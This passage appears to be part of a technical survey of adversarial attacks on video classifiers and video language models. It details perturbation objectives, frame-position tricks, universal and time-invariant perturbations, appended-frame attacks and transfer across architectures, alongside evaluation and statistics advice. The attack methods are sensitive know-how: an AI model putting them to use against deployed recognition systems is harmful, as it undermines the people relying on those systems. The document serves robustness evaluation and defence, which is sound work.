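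The early layers of ir-CSN don't skip frames, and its vulnerability depends much less on which frame is altered. At a budget of 16, the attack fools the model on at least 75.4% of clips, wherever the altered frame is. The rate rises near the ends of the clip, which Hwang and colleagues attribute to the blank padding there.

Random noise of up to 64 steps also reveals the most vulnerable position, and 100 clips were enough to find it. An evaluator can therefore look for weak positions in a new classifier without computing gradients.

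These positions make it harder to attack several overlapping clips by altering one frame. In the 300-frame example, clips that share a frame start 26 or 52 frames apart, which is 13 or 26 positions. Neither is a multiple of four, so a frame at a vulnerable position in one clip is never at a vulnerable position in another. Frame 60 is at I3D's weakest position in the first clip but at stronger ones in the next two. To hit a vulnerable position in every clip, the attacker would have to alter ten frames instead of five. With a 280-frame video, the clips start 24 frames, or 12 positions, apart, so one frame can be at a vulnerable position in three clips, and four frames are enough for all ten.

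### The same attack on a live stream

Hwang and colleagues also computed universal perturbations, using the average gradient over many videos. These required budgets of 32 to 64. With 1,500 training videos and a budget of 32, a universal perturbation at the most vulnerable position fooled each of the three networks on more than 80% of clips from 1,000 other videos.

An attacker who doesn't know where clips begin in a stream can use the regular spacing of the vulnerable positions. The attacker adds the universal perturbation to four frames in every 32, choosing frame numbers that leave four different remainders when divided by 4. Frames 1, 10, 19 and 24 would work, as would frames 1 to 4. Wherever the clip starts, one of the four is at a vulnerable position. With 1,000 training videos, this time-invariant version fooled I3D and SlowFast on more than 70% of clips at every budget tested. Unlike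 the circular patterns of Li and colleagues, it needs no training on shifted copies.

The calculation assumes that the classifier reads consecutive frames of the stream. If it reads every second frame, the vulnerable positions are eight stream frames apart, and a block of four consecutive altered frames includes one of them for only half of the possible clip starts. The attacker could instead alter eight consecutive frames in every 64, which would alter the same proportion of the stream.

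The perturbation may also be easier to see than the one-frame attack. Fifteen viewers compared original videos with versions containing one altered frame. They reported a difference less often than they did for pairs of identical videos. But that test only covered budgets up to 16 and didn't include the universal perturbations.

All these success rates are for single clips, and the paper contains no results averaged over several clips of a video. With averaging, the one-frame and time-invariant attacks would probably have very different success rates. A single altered frame leaves most clips clean, so even a 100% success rate on the clips that contain it may change few video labels. The time-invariant attack alters only one frame in eight, but this affects every clip, so the attacked-clip guarantee does not protect against it.

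### Memory, convolution and added frames

A local change can also spread in other ways. Convolution and pooling over time carry it to neighbouring time steps in the networks above. Wei, Zhu and Su (2018), in *Sparse Adversarial Perturbations for Videos*, relied on the memory of recurrent networks instead. Chen, Xie and colleagues (2019), in *Appending Adversarial Frames for Universal Video Attack*, left the original frames unchanged and added new ones at the end. The table compares the designs:

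| Attack | Altered or added frames | Success rate | What the rate counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution, Hwang and colleagues | 1 of 32 | 60% to 100% | Single clips |
| Recurrent memory, Wei and colleagues | 8 of 40 | 100% | Videos of 40 frames |
| | 4 of 40 | 91.8% | |
| | 1 of 40 | 59.7% | |
| Appended frames, Chen and colleagues | 2 of 28 | 95.1% to 100% | Single 28-frame inputs, treated as videos |

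The recurrent attack used UCF-101, and the appended-frame rates in the table are also for UCF-101.

In the networks that Wei and colleagues attacked, an image network extracts features from each frame and a recurrent network reads them in order. The system produces an output for every frame, and Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2019) specify in the conference version that it averages these outputs to get the final label. To find a sparse perturbation $E$ for video $X$, the attacker minimises

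$$\lambda \sum_t \lVert E_t \rVert_2 - \log\big(1 - p_y(X + E)\big)$$

where $E_t$ is the change to frame $t$ and $p_y$ is the probability of the true class. The first term adds up the lengths of the changes, which favours leaving some frames completely unaltered. The second term grows when the network still recognises the action, and $\lambda$ sets the balance. A mask can also restrict the attack to chosen frames.

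Only this penalty limits the size of the changes, so an attacker with fewer frames can compensate by altering them more. The mean change per pixel rose from 0.07 when all 40 frames were available to 1.93 when only one was. The 59.7% success rate is therefore not comparable with a one-frame result under a fixed limit on the size of the changes.

Wei and colleagues showed the effect of the network's memory by altering only the first eight frames. The network kept mislabeling the clean frames that followed, although in one of four plotted examples it labeled the last four correctly. If the effect also fades after about 36 frames in a longer video, most of the frame outputs will be correct, and their average may be too.

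Cutting the video into clips would stop the effect sooner. A 180-frame video gives four non-overlapping clips of 40 frames. If the system clears its memory before each clip, changes to the first clip can't affect the other three. Averaging the clips' probabilities would then preserve the label if those three had an average margin above 0.33.

Wei and colleagues came closer to testing an average over clips when they removed the recurrent network, so that the model averaged over frames without memory, and altered the first 20 of the 40 frames. The attack succeeded on 87.3% of videos, compared with 95.2% to 100% for three types of recurrent network. Averaging offered some protection even with half the frames altered. The paper does not report this model's results with one, four or eight altered frames, where averaging should help more because most frames are clean.

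Hwang and colleagues later ran the sparse attack on convolutional networks, where it fooled I3D on 81% of clips, SlowFast on 72% and ir-CSN on 68%. They attribute the lower rates to the attack's reliance on recurrent memory. But they don't report how many frames it altered or by how much, so the comparison doesn't show which attack is more efficient.

### Adding frames to the end

Chen and colleagues extended 24-frame inputs to 28 frames by adding two more frames from the original video and two adversarial frames. The adversarial frames looked like a closing screen with the words "thanks for watching". In their example, adding the unperturbed screen left the label unchanged, but adding the perturbed one changed it from "bench press" to "surfing". They tested six networks, including recurrent and 3D convolutional ones, on videos the networks had classified correctly.

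The attack was less reliable when one perturbation had to work on many videos or when it had to produce a specific wrong label. Two universal frames, added to any UCF-101 video, fooled one network on 98.4% of videos but another on only 47.1%. Targeted attacks, which carry over most reliably when clip predictions are averaged, succeeded on 27.4% to 98.1% of videos.

Some of the networks also had low accuracy on clean videos. Clean accuracy on UCF-101 ranged from 34.5% to 94.9%, a spread that Chen and colleagues attribute mainly to the frames available at test time. When a low-accuracy network classifies a video correctly, it may often do so by a small margin, which makes the video easier to attack.

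Because each 28-frame input contains the adversarial frames, the experiment doesn't test a system that samples clips from a longer video. Adding two frames to the 300-frame example would put them only in the last of the ten clips, which would read one of them. The other nine clips would need an average margin of just 0.11 to preserve the label. A five-second closing screen would have more influence. Its 150 frames would extend the video to 450, and four of the ten evenly spaced clips would contain some of the screen, including three that contained nothing else. The other six clips would then need an average margin above 0.67 to preserve the label.

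### Classifiers that skip most of the video

A much simpler attack works if the classifier always reads the same few frames. In *Deceiving Google's Cloud Video Intelligence API Built for Summarizing Videos*, Hosseini, Xiao and Poovendran (2017) inserted an unrelated image into videos once every two seconds, or one frame in 50 at 25 frames per second. Google's video labeling service then returned only labels for the inserted image.

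In *Attacking Automatic Video Analysis Algorithms*, Hosseini, Xiao and colleagues (2017) made a one-minute video from a single picture of a building and replaced one frame per second with a picture of a car. All the labels the service returned described the car if the replaced frame was the first of each second, and the building if it was any other frame. The service evidently analyzed only the first frame of each second, so replacing 4% of the frames was enough to replace all of the classifier's input.

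The earlier attack, which inserted an image every two seconds, replaced only half of the frames that the service read, but the original content still disappeared from the labels. This is possibly because the inserted image was the same each time while the original scenes varied, so the image's labels could have the highest average, though the service's aggregation rule is unknown. Some confidence scores were lower than with an image every second, such as 91% instead of 98% for "laptop", and inserting the image even less often brought back some of the original labels.

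These results are for whole videos, but the attacker replaced complete frames. Hosseini and colleagues found that videos made of conventional adversarial examples did not fool the service. Blending 25% of the new image with 75% of the original frame did fool it, and adding noise to 5% of the pixels in each frame that the service read was enough to produce unrelated labels.

Random replacement was much less effective. When Hosseini and colleagues replaced two random frames per second, the labels stayed mostly the same and none described the inserted image. The attacker had changed twice as many frames, but only about five of the 60 frames the service read would have been altered. A defender can get the same protection by sampling frames at random.

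Sampling at completely random times would make the gaps between frames uneven. Li and Wang (2020), in *Adversarially Robust Frame Sampling with Bounded Irregularities*, proposed a compromise that takes one frame from each interval of length $t$. The first position is random, and each later frame comes one interval after the last, plus or minus a small random shift. If the shift would move a frame into another interval, the sampler reflects the frame's position back from the boundary. Every moment then has the same chance of selection. A single random offset for the whole video would not be enough, because an attacker could try several videos until one matched.

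They proved that if some content has a total duration of $\mu$, the chance that the sampler misses all of it is at most

$$e^{-\delta\mu/(2n)}$$

Here $\delta$ is a lower bound on the sampling density, and $n$ is the number of intervals after which the sampler's position hardly depends on its earlier positions. The attacker therefore can't hide most of a long video between the samples. The theorem guarantees that the classifier reads some of the original content, but not that it returns the correct label. The irregular sampling slightly reduced accuracy in a test on YouTube-8M, a collection of millions of labelled videos. Li and Wang say that the original Google service read the first frame of each second, so later versions may sample differently.

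Video language models, which answer questions about a video in text, also skip most frames. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Video Large Language Models* (2026) lists Video-LLaMA2, InternVL2.5 and NVILA among those that take a few evenly spaced frames, while VideoAgent and others select key frames or adapt the sampling to the video. In *CAVALRY-V* (2025), Zhang, Hu and colleagues argue that perturbing only certain frames may therefore fail against a model that samples frames differently. They did not test this directly, and their attack perturbs every frame.

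The frame numbers in *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception* (2026) make it possible to calculate how large the mismatch could be. The paper attacks Qwen3-VL, a video language model, using five-second clips of 150 frames. At a sampling rate of one frame per second, the model reads frames 0, 50, 99 and 149. Suppose an attacker perturbs only these four and the operator then changes the rate:

| Sampling rate | Frames the model reads | Perturbed frames among them |
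|---|---|---|
| 1 per second | 4 | 4 |
| 2 per second | 10 | 4 |
| 4 per second | 20 | 2 |

At two frames per second, the evenly spaced positions happen to include all four perturbed frames, but at four per second they include only the first and last. The TokRA attack had a strict success rate between 55% and 63% at every frame rate tested. However, each perturbation was computed and tested at the same frame rate, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the attack's success would remain after a change from four perturbed frames out of four to two out of 20.

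## Testing a classifier the attacker has not seen

An attacker without access to a classifier's weights often doesn't know how it samples frames either. A perturbation computed on a surrogate model then has to work on a different network with a different sampler and aggregation rule.

An attack can succeed after each change separately and still fail when both apply. Suppose that a perturbation easily changes the surrogate's label for a video, with all ten clips giving the true class 0.05 and one wrong class 0.90. On the target, it fools seven of the ten clips, but only narrowly:

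| | True class | Wrong class |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the seven fooled clips | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| Each of the other three clips | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| Mean of all ten | 0.505 | 0.36 |

The attack changes the surrogate's video label and makes the target misclassify 70% of the clips, but the target's video label stays correct. Multiplying the surrogate's video-level success rate by the target's clip-level rate wouldn't predict this, because the video-level rate depends on the surrogate's margins rather than the target's, and the clip-level rate doesn't account for margins.

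### Other optical flow algorithms

Inkawhich and colleagues tried their attacks on two systems that compute optical flow with classical algorithms instead of FlowNet2. TV-L1, which FlowNet2 had been trained to imitate, finds a flow field that fits both frames without varying too much from pixel to pixel. Farneback fits a quadratic polynomial to the neighborhood of each pixel. Each system had its own ResNet-152, trained on that algorithm's flow fields. The attacker computed all gradients on the FlowNet2 system.

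The table gives the percentages of stacks that the two systems still classified correctly:

| Budget | One-shot, TV-L1 | One-shot, Farneback | Refreshed, TV-L1 | Refreshed, Farneback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 69.61 | 68.94 | 69.61 | 68.94 |
| 0.005 | 65.34 | 68.26 | 62.49 | 65.48 |
| 0.015 | 58.66 | 60.34 | 54.85 | 53.84 |
| 0.02 | 50.19 | 40.56 | 43.53 | 36.62 |
| 0.025 | 44.27 | 34.88 | 37.53 | 31.62 |
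| 0.035 | 29.76 | 28.01 | 23.75 | 25.10 |

At the smallest budget, the one-shot attack fools about 6% of the stacks that the TV-L1 system classified correctly, 1% for Farneback and 65% for FlowNet2. At the largest budget, the rates are 57%, 59% and 83%. (The paper also gives TV-L1's clean accuracy as 70.72%, which would raise the TV-L1 rates by about a point.) FlowNet2 learned to imitate TV-L1's output, but it evidently doesn't respond to perturbations in the same way.

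Farneback resists weak perturbations better than TV-L1 but loses almost 20 points of accuracy between budgets of 0.015 and 0.02. Inkawhich and colleagues couldn't explain the reversal. It doesn't hold in every case, since TV-L1 is less accurate than Farneback under the refreshed attack at 0.035.

Only the one-shot results measure transfer alone. In the refreshed attack, the attacker takes gradients from the FlowNet2 system but checks the target's label after altering each frame and stops once it is wrong. This requires access to the target's output and gives the attacker up to 11 attempts per stack. Even so, at the largest budget, the refreshed attack lowers accuracy by only 6 points more than the one-shot attack for TV-L1 and 3 points more for Farneback, compared with 13 for FlowNet2.

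None of these results are for whole videos, and a low success rate on stacks is especially hard to convert into a rate for videos. Suppose a video has seven stacks, the system takes a majority vote, and all fooled stacks agree on a class. If stacks are fooled independently, a 6% stack rate changes only about 0.04% of video labels, and a 57% rate changes 65%. If the attack fools either all the stacks of a video or none, the video rates are the same as the stack rates, 6% and 57%. Transferred attacks often fool fewer than half of the stacks, so voting helps the defender unless the successes cluster in the same videos.

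### Averaging gradients over shifted clips

One way to improve transfer is to stop the perturbation from fitting the surrogate's treatment of time too closely. Wei, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Boosting the Transferability of Video Adversarial Examples via Temporal Translation*, do this by averaging gradients over shifted copies of the clip. (This is a different group from the one that developed the sparse attacks on recurrent networks.)

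At each step, the attacker moves the frames of the altered clip forward or backward by up to $L$ positions, with frames that leave one end returning at the other. The surrogate gives a gradient for every shifted copy. The attacker then moves each gradient back into the original frame order and takes a weighted sum:

$$g = \sum_{i=-L}^{L} w_i\, T_{-i}\Big(\nabla J\big(f(T_i(x+\delta)), y\big)\Big)$$

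Here $T_i$ shifts a clip by $i$ frames, $f$ is the surrogate, $J$ is the loss, $x$ is the clip and $\delta$ is the perturbation. The usual setting is $L = 7$, with the largest weights on the smallest shifts. Each step therefore takes 15 gradients instead of one.

Temporal translation shifts the video and perturbation together, unlike the circular patterns of Li and colleagues, which move relative to the video. Each change therefore stays on its own frame while the surrogate reads that frame at different positions. Something similar happens when a classifier draws overlapping clips from an edited video, so temporal translation might help an attack transfer to a new sampler as well as a new network. However, the shifts are probably too small for the usual ten clips. In the ten-second example that uses every other frame, a frame moves about 13 positions from one clip to the next.

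The method rests on the idea that different networks find different frames important. To test it, Wei and colleagues ranked the frames of 400 Kinetics-400 clips by importance for six networks, and compared the rankings. A rank correlation of 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. In the version they published in 2022, Wei and colleagues report these correlations:

| How they measured a frame's importance | Same design, different depth | Different designs |
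|---|---|---|
| Replace the frame with zeros | 0.19 to 0.28 | 0.06 to 0.13 |
| Replace it with the mean of its neighbours | 0.17 to 0.23 | 0.04 to 0.13 |
| Gradient-based attention map | 0.41 to 0.74 | −0.02 to 0.24 |

The networks seem to depend on different frames, but the first two measures predict transfer poorly. The 50-layer and 101-layer non-local networks have correlations of only 0.26 and 0.23, yet attacks computed on the larger one fool the smaller one at high rates even with little shifting. Consecutive frames look so similar that their exact order of importance may be mostly noise.

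When each pixel value could change by at most 16 on the 0-to-255 scale, temporal translation had an average success rate of 61.56% on Kinetics-400 and 48.60% on UCF-101 against networks other than the surrogate. It also improved existing attacks. Adding it to an iterated attack with momentum, which carries part of each gradient over to the next step, raised the success rate from 40.60% to 63.50% on Kinetics-400 and from 33.58% to 44.80% on UCF-101.

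Temporal translation helped more with some surrogates than with others. For ordinary iterated attacks computed on the non-local and SlowFast networks, it raised the success rate by more than 30 percentage points against every unfamiliar target. It helped much less for attacks computed on the Temporal Pyramid Network (TPN), which combines features at several speeds. Nearby shifts worked better than random ones. In a ten-step attack computed on the non-local network, the average success rate was 43.37% with nearby shifts and 23.25% with random shifts.

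Wei and colleagues also found that ordinary iterated attacks transferred worse than single-step ones, although several iterated attacks on image models transferred better. They think repeated steps fit the perturbation too closely to the surrogate. The refreshed flow attack may have lost much of its advantage on TV-L1 and Farneback for the same reason. So the strongest white-box attack may not be the best one to try on an unfamiliar classifier.

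### From convolutional networks to transformers

The six networks in that study are all convolutional, so the results do not show what happens with video transformers, which relate distant parts of a clip through attention. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ReToMe-VA*, tested temporal translation on both kinds. They used 400 Kinetics-400 clips, one per class, that all the networks classified correctly. The table gives the percentages fooled, with the surrogate's own result in brackets:

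| Target | From Slow-50 | From TPN-50 | From VTN | From Motionformer | From TimeSformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow-50 | (99.00) | 92.00 | 11.25 | 12.75 | 10.75 |
| Slow-101 | 74.00 | 52.50 | 10.00 | 12.50 | 10.00 |
| TPN-50 | 96.50 | (100.00) | 10.50 | 11.00 | 10.25 |
| TPN-101 | 72.00 | 53.25 | 5.50 | 8.00 | 6.25 |
| R(2+1)D-50 | 66.25 | 63.50 | 56.00 | 57.75 | 57.00 |
| VTN | 5.50 | 4.75 | (100.00) | 91.75 | 85.25 |
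| Motionformer | 3.50 | 2.25 | 64.50 | (100.00) | 57.25 |
| TimeSformer | 6.75 | 8.25 | 83.50 | 86.50 | (100.00) |
| Video Swin | 10.75 | 8.25 | 14.25 | 29.50 | 16.00 |

The first five targets are convolutional and the last four are transformers. With Slow-50 as the surrogate, the success rate falls from 99% to an average of 6.6% on the transformers. Attacks computed on transformers do little better on the convolutional targets, except on R(2+1)D.

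R(2+1)D is probably a special case. Attacks that mainly recolour the frames also fool it on about half of the clips or more, even when they fool their own surrogate on fewer than 40%. It may therefore be fooled so often because it is sensitive to altered frames in general. Including it in an average makes transfer between the two kinds of network look much better than it is.

Even among models of the same kind, a shared design does not reliably predict how well an attack transfers. A perturbation computed on Slow-50 transfers better to TPN-50 (96.5%) than to Slow-101 (74%), the deeper version of its own design. Attacks from TPN-50 follow the same pattern. Slow-50 and TPN-50 have backbones of the same depth, which appears to matter more here than the rest of the design. Video Swin resists attacks from other transformers almost as well as those from convolutional networks, except when the surrogate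 is Motionformer.

An evaluator who tries only convolutional surrogates could therefore mistake a surrogate mismatch for robustness in a transformer. The same table suggests that the opposite mistake is also possible, because a high average over several targets may come mostly from networks that closely resemble the surrogate.

Gao and colleagues propose an attack that narrows the gap using Stable Diffusion, an image generator that turns noise into a picture in many small steps. The attacker converts each frame into the generator's internal representation, then adjusts that representation during the last five of 20 steps to raise the surrogate's loss. A second loss keeps the layout of each frame close to the original. The attack also merges matching parts of different frames during the calculation, so the frames change consistently and affect one another's gradients.

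This attack fools the four transformers on 25% to 40% of clips when it is computed on Slow-50. When it is computed on Motionformer, it fools the Slow and TPN networks on about 43% of clips and Video Swin on 63.75%. The attack does not limit how much each pixel can change, which could explain part of its advantage over temporal translation. Even so, its frames are closer to the originals than temporal translation's are, by standard measures of image quality.

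The diffusion attack also withstands image compression better than temporal translation does. With Slow-50 as the surrogate, JPEG compression lowers the diffusion attack's average success rate over the eight unfamiliar networks from 54.6% to 52.7%, and temporal translation's from 41.9% to 31.7%. This matters for uploaded videos, although video compression also works across frames and may have a different effect.

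### Attacks computed on image models

An attacker can use an image classifier instead of a video model as the surrogate. An earlier attack called Image To Video (I2V) feeds each frame to an ordinary image classifier, changes the frame until the network's internal features differ as much as possible from the original ones, and then puts the frames back in order. Because the classifier processes each frame separately, the perturbation doesn't depend on where a clip starts. In principle, this makes I2V suitable for a target whose sampler is unknown.

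I2V ignores the relations between frames, which Wang, Guo and Wang, in *Global-Local Characteristic Excited Cross-Modal Attacks from Images to Videos*, add in two ways. The global part blends several frames $x_i$ with weights $\alpha_i$ that sum to 1, and blends the altered frames with the same weights. The attacker makes the features of these two blends as different as possible. The local part makes neighbouring altered frames look different from each other to the image model. With $g$ for the features and $\delta_i$ for the change to frame $i$, the attacker minimises

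$$\mathbb{E}_{\alpha}\left[\cos\Big(g\big(\textstyle\sum_i \alpha_i x_i\big),\, g\big(\textstyle\sum_i \alpha_i (x_i+\delta_i)\big)\Big)\right] + \frac{\lambda}{T-1}\sum_{i=1}^{T-1}\cos\big(g(x_i+\delta_i),\, g(x_{i+1}+\delta_{i+1})\big)$$

where cos is the cosine similarity, $T$ is the number of frames and $\lambda$ balances the two parts. In practice, the attacker blends random groups of frames with equal weights.

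The local part can work only if image and video models give correlated similarities between neighbouring frames. On 400 Kinetics-400 videos, Wang and colleagues found correlations between 0.91 and almost 1.00 between four image models and a TPN video network. They report better transfer than with video surrogates. However, unlike I2V, the local part depends on how the target samples frames. If the target reads every fourth frame, the consecutive frames it receives are not the neighbours that the attacker separated.

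In *Breaking Temporal Consistency*, Kim, Son and colleagues (2023) use a similar idea to make a universal perturbation without any videos. They optimise a pattern of 32 frames on 10,000 ImageNet photographs. One term of the objective changes the features of each photograph, as in I2V. For the other, they add different frames of the pattern to the same photograph and make the results as dissimilar as possible. This second term compares pattern frames that are one or two positions apart, so some of the effect might remain if a classifier reads every second frame.

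The attacker repeats the pattern for as long as the video runs. With a budget of 16/255, the average success rate over six networks was 79.31% on Kinetics-400 and 51.96% on UCF-101. The Kinetics-400 inputs had 64 frames, so the 32-frame pattern ran twice. Shifting the pattern by one to eight frames made little difference in a test on UCF-101, and two-frame patterns were about as effective. The shift test covers an unknown starting frame, but not a different frame rate or averaging over several clips.

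These success rates may include videos that the networks misclassified before the attack. Kim and colleagues define success as how often the target mislabels the altered videos, and they don't mention excluding earlier errors. Several of the lowest rates for rival attacks on UCF-101 are close to the networks' ordinary error rates. For example, one attack has a 5.52% success rate against a network that misclassifies 6.4% of videos without any attack. If earlier errors count and stay wrong under attack, the success rates on correctly classified videos would be about 71% on Kinetics-400 and 47% on UCF-101.

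### Attacks on shared foundation models

Many developers now start from a public video foundation model, a large network that has learned general features from huge datasets. They either add a small task-specific network on top or continue training the whole model. An attacker can then use the public model as the surrogate without knowing the task.

Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *From Pretrain to Pain*, designed an attack for this situation. It has three objectives. The first moves the features of the altered video away from those of the original. The second makes it hard to match the features of each altered frame with those of its original. The third makes the features of consecutive altered frames less alike.

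They tested it on action detectors, which find the start and end of each action in a long video as well as its label. The measure, mean average precision (mAP), rewards both correct labels and correct times. With a budget of 8/255 and VideoMAE as the surrogate, the results on the THUMOS14 collection were:

| Detector | Use of VideoMAE | mAP without attack | After a standard momentum attack | After the new attack with momentum |
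|---|---|---|---|---|
| ActionFormer | Unchanged | 50.40 | 6.73 | 0.12 |
| TriDet | Unchanged | 49.85 | 6.77 | 0.44 |
| DyFaDet | Unchanged | 49.85 | 7.02 | 0.29 |
| AdaTAD | Further trained | 53.17 | 19.18 | 4.07 |

Further training gave AdaTAD some protection, but far too little to make it useful. Most of the improvement over the standard attack came from the second objective. In a version without momentum, adding this objective lowered the average mAP from 10.98 to 4.00. Adding the third objective instead, which makes consecutive frames dissimilar and is central to the attack of Kim and colleagues, lowered it only to 9.90.

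These attacks are only partly black-box, because the attacker knows the weights the detector uses to extract features or the weights its training started from. The large drops in mAP are therefore weak evidence of how well the attacks would work on a target with an unrelated backbone. The comparison with the convolutional and transformer networks suggests that they could be much less successful against such a target.

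The same study also attacked video language models. With the encoder of VideoLLaVA as the surrogate, the attack changed 42.10% of correct answers on average over 20 tasks, compared with 29.52% for the ordinary iterated attack. Against LLaVA-NeXT, it did only slightly better than a standard momentum attack, at 52.75% compared with 51.51%. With a larger budget of 16/255, perturbations computed on the SigLIP image encoder changed 48.8% of correct action-recognition answers from Gemini-2.0-flash and 33.3% from GPT5-mini. These commercial models are the study's clearest test of an unfamiliar target, but the rates come from at most 100 videos, so the margin of error is at least 10 percentage points.

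Lu and colleagues also came close to testing a changed sampler when they applied temporal jittering, frame dropping, smoothing and resampling to the attacked videos before detection. Average mAP was then 13.1, compared with 1.2 for the attack with momentum and without this defence. When the attacker averaged gradients over these transformations, mAP fell to 10.1. Changing the frames restored only part of the lost performance. The results combine all four changes and include no scores for clean videos treated the same way, so the effect of resampling alone is unknown.

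### How many clips each test used

None of these studies reports how often a perturbation from one classifier changes another's label after averaging or voting over several clips. The details they do give are:

| Study | Test input | Clips per test video | Aggregation rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inkawhich and colleagues, transfer test | Stacks of 11 frames | Not stated; scored stack by stack | None |
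| Wei and colleagues | 32 frames from a span of 64 | One | None described |
| Gao and colleagues | One clip per class | One | None described |
| Wang and colleagues | One video per class | Not stated; settings follow I2V | Not stated |
| Kim and colleagues | 32 or 64 frames | Not stated | Not stated |
| Lu and colleagues | Long videos for detection, shorter ones for questions | Not stated | No clip vote or average described |

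Wei et al. and Gao et al. kept only clips that every network they tested classified correctly. This makes the targets comparable, but it favours easy clips, which probably have larger margins than usual. A whole video also contains harder clips, including some that the target already gets wrong, so a perturbation that fails on the selected clip could still change the video label.

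## Designing the test and reporting its result

To test whether a clip-level result holds for the full system, an evaluator has to measure the clip-level and video-level success rates on the same perturbed videos. This takes little extra computation, because a system that averages or votes over clips already scores every clip. Most of the work is in fixing the details of the test beforehand, so that any gap between the two rates has an identifiable cause.

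### What to fix before the attack

The evaluator first records how the classifier reads a video:

- the frame rate after decoding, the clip length and the spacing between the frames of a clip
- the number of clips, their stride and the crops
- how the sampler fills a clip when the video is too short (it may loop the video or repeat the last frame, so that one altered frame enters the clip several times)
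- the aggregation rule, including whether it averages probabilities or logits, and any smoothing

The safest record is a list of the frame numbers used in each clip, because rounding alone can determine whether a given frame appears in three clips or in none.

MMAction2, an open-source toolbox for video classification, gives contributors an example results table that includes much of this information. It lists the accuracy, the training sampler as "1x1x3" (one frame per clip, three clips) and the testing protocol as "25 clips x 10 crop". Training therefore uses three single frames and testing uses 250 views, so an attack computed on a training-style input would cover very little of the test input. The table omits the aggregation rule, which is in the configuration file.

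The perturbation budget needs a limit per pixel and a limit on the number of altered frames in the whole video. The number of steps or queries also needs a limit. Success rates are hard to compare without these figures, because attacks that succeed about equally often can need very different numbers of queries. In *Robustness Evaluation for Video Models with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Ramesh Babu, Mousavi and colleagues compare attacks on a Temporal Shift Module classifier using UCF-101. An earlier attack succeeds on 96% of videos with a mean perturbation of 3.36 and 1,138 queries, while one version of their own succeeds on 94% with a mean perturbation of 2.49 and 306 queries, about a quarter as many.

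The test videos should be a random sample of those that the full system labels correctly without an attack. The sample should include videos with some misclassified clips, since excluding these videos would bias the sample towards easy ones.

### Four runs on each video

Each video then goes through the classifier after four different treatments, all within the same budget:

1. The published clip attack, with its own stopping rule.
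2. The same attack with the full number of steps, even after a clip's label has changed.
3. A joint attack that computes the loss from the aggregated video score.
4. Random noise of the same size.

When clips overlap, the attacker must choose one version of each shared frame. One way is to attack the clips in time order, adjusting the shared frames for each later clip within the budget. The evaluator should then save the video and score all its clips again, because an adjustment for the fourth clip can undo a success on the third. Saving the video in the format the system normally receives also shows whether the perturbation survives compression.

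With the same budget and number of steps, the joint attack should change at least as many video labels as the clip attacks. If it changes fewer, the optimisation has probably failed, and the evaluator should fix it before drawing conclusions about robustness.

For the noise run, the evaluator can take the finished perturbation and randomly flip the sign of each pixel's change. This keeps the size of every change and the choice of frames but destroys the pattern. For a flickering attack, which shifts the colour of whole frames, flipping the sign for each whole frame makes more sense. Some clips have such small margins that almost any disturbance changes their label, and averaging may hide most of those errors. If noise changes 15% of clip labels and 2% of video labels, part of the gap under attack comes from these fragile clips. Running the clean videos through the same saving and decoding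 steps also helps, since compression alone can change a few labels.

The test should attack the system with any defence included. If the system blurs or shuffles frames before classifying them, the attacker should compute gradients through that step, averaging them over many random draws if the step is random. Such an adaptive attack can be badly tuned, as it apparently was in the shuffling study by Hwang and colleagues, so a video should count as robust only if both the ordinary and the adaptive attack fail on it.

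The evaluator should store the score of every class for every clip, before and after each attack, because most of the later analysis can be done with these scores alone. For 200 videos with ten clips each and 400 classes, this is 1.6 million numbers per attack, or about 6 megabytes.

### Comparing the fooled clips with the video label

Two percentages can't show whether an attack fools all the clips in some videos or some of the clips in all of them. A table of video outcomes by number of fooled clips can. In this invented example, the classifier initially labels 200 videos and all ten clips of each correctly:

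| Fooled clips in the video | Videos | Label kept | Label changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| 2 | 30 | 28 | 2 |
| 5 | 34 | 21 | 13 |
| 8 | 45 | 9 | 36 |
| 10 | 71 | 4 | 67 |
| Total | 200 | 82 | 118 |

The attack fools 1,300 of the 2,000 clips (65%) and changes 59% of the video labels. The first videos to examine are the four that keep their label even though all ten clips are fooled. When clip probabilities are averaged, this can happen only if the classifier assigns the clips more than one wrong class. In the two videos that change label after two clips are fooled, the other eight clips probably had small margins before the attack.

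### How certain the two rates are

The 2,000 clips in the example carry much less information than 2,000 independent ones, because clips from the same video tend to succeed or fail together. *Application of the hierarchical bootstrap to multi-level data in neuroscience* describes the standard correction for recordings of many neurons in each animal, in 2020. It divides the sample size by the design effect, $1 + \rho(B-1)$, where $B$ is the number of observations per group and $\rho$ is the correlation within a group. For 200 videos with ten clips each and a correlation of 0.5, the effective number of clips is

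$$\frac{200 \times 10}{1 + 0.5 \times 9} \approx 364$$

More clips per video add very little. With 25 clips per video, the effective number rises only to 385, and adding more clips can never raise it above 400. Doubling the number of videos instead raises it to 727.

The evaluator can estimate the design effect from the stored results. If $r$ is the clip-level success rate and $V$ is the variance, across videos, of the share of fooled clips, then

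$$1 + \rho(B-1) \approx \frac{B\,V}{r(1-r)}$$

In the example, $V$ is 0.125 and $r$ is 0.65, which gives a design effect of 5.5 and a correlation of 0.5. The 95% interval for the clip rate is therefore about 60% to 70%. Treating the clips as independent would give 63% to 67%, which is far too narrow. The interval for the video rate is about 52% to 66%.

Both rates come from the same videos, so the overlap between these two intervals doesn't mean the gap could be zero. A better method is to subtract each video's share of fooled clips from its outcome, counting a changed label as 1 and a kept label as 0. The average of these differences is −6 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 4.6, so aggregation protects this imaginary classifier slightly. Reducing the margin of error to two points would take about 1,000 videos. With 200 videos, it would be hard to detect a gap as small as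 the 1.6 to 2.9 points that Inkawhich and colleagues found for their one-shot attack.

The usual formula for these intervals, the Wald interval, works poorly near 0% and 100%, where many attack results lie. If an attack fools all 100 videos in a test, the Wald interval has zero width, while the Wilson interval runs from about 96% to 100%. In simulations of text classifiers, *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (Anglin, 2026) found the Wald interval among the least accurate and the Wilson interval more reliable. The paper also covers texts grouped by author, which raise the same problem as clips grouped by video. Accurate intervals for grouped texts required adjusting both the effective sample size and the degrees of freedom. The degrees-of-freedom adjustment matters mainly in small tests. With 20 videos, it raises the multiplier in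 the formula from 1.96 to about 2.09.

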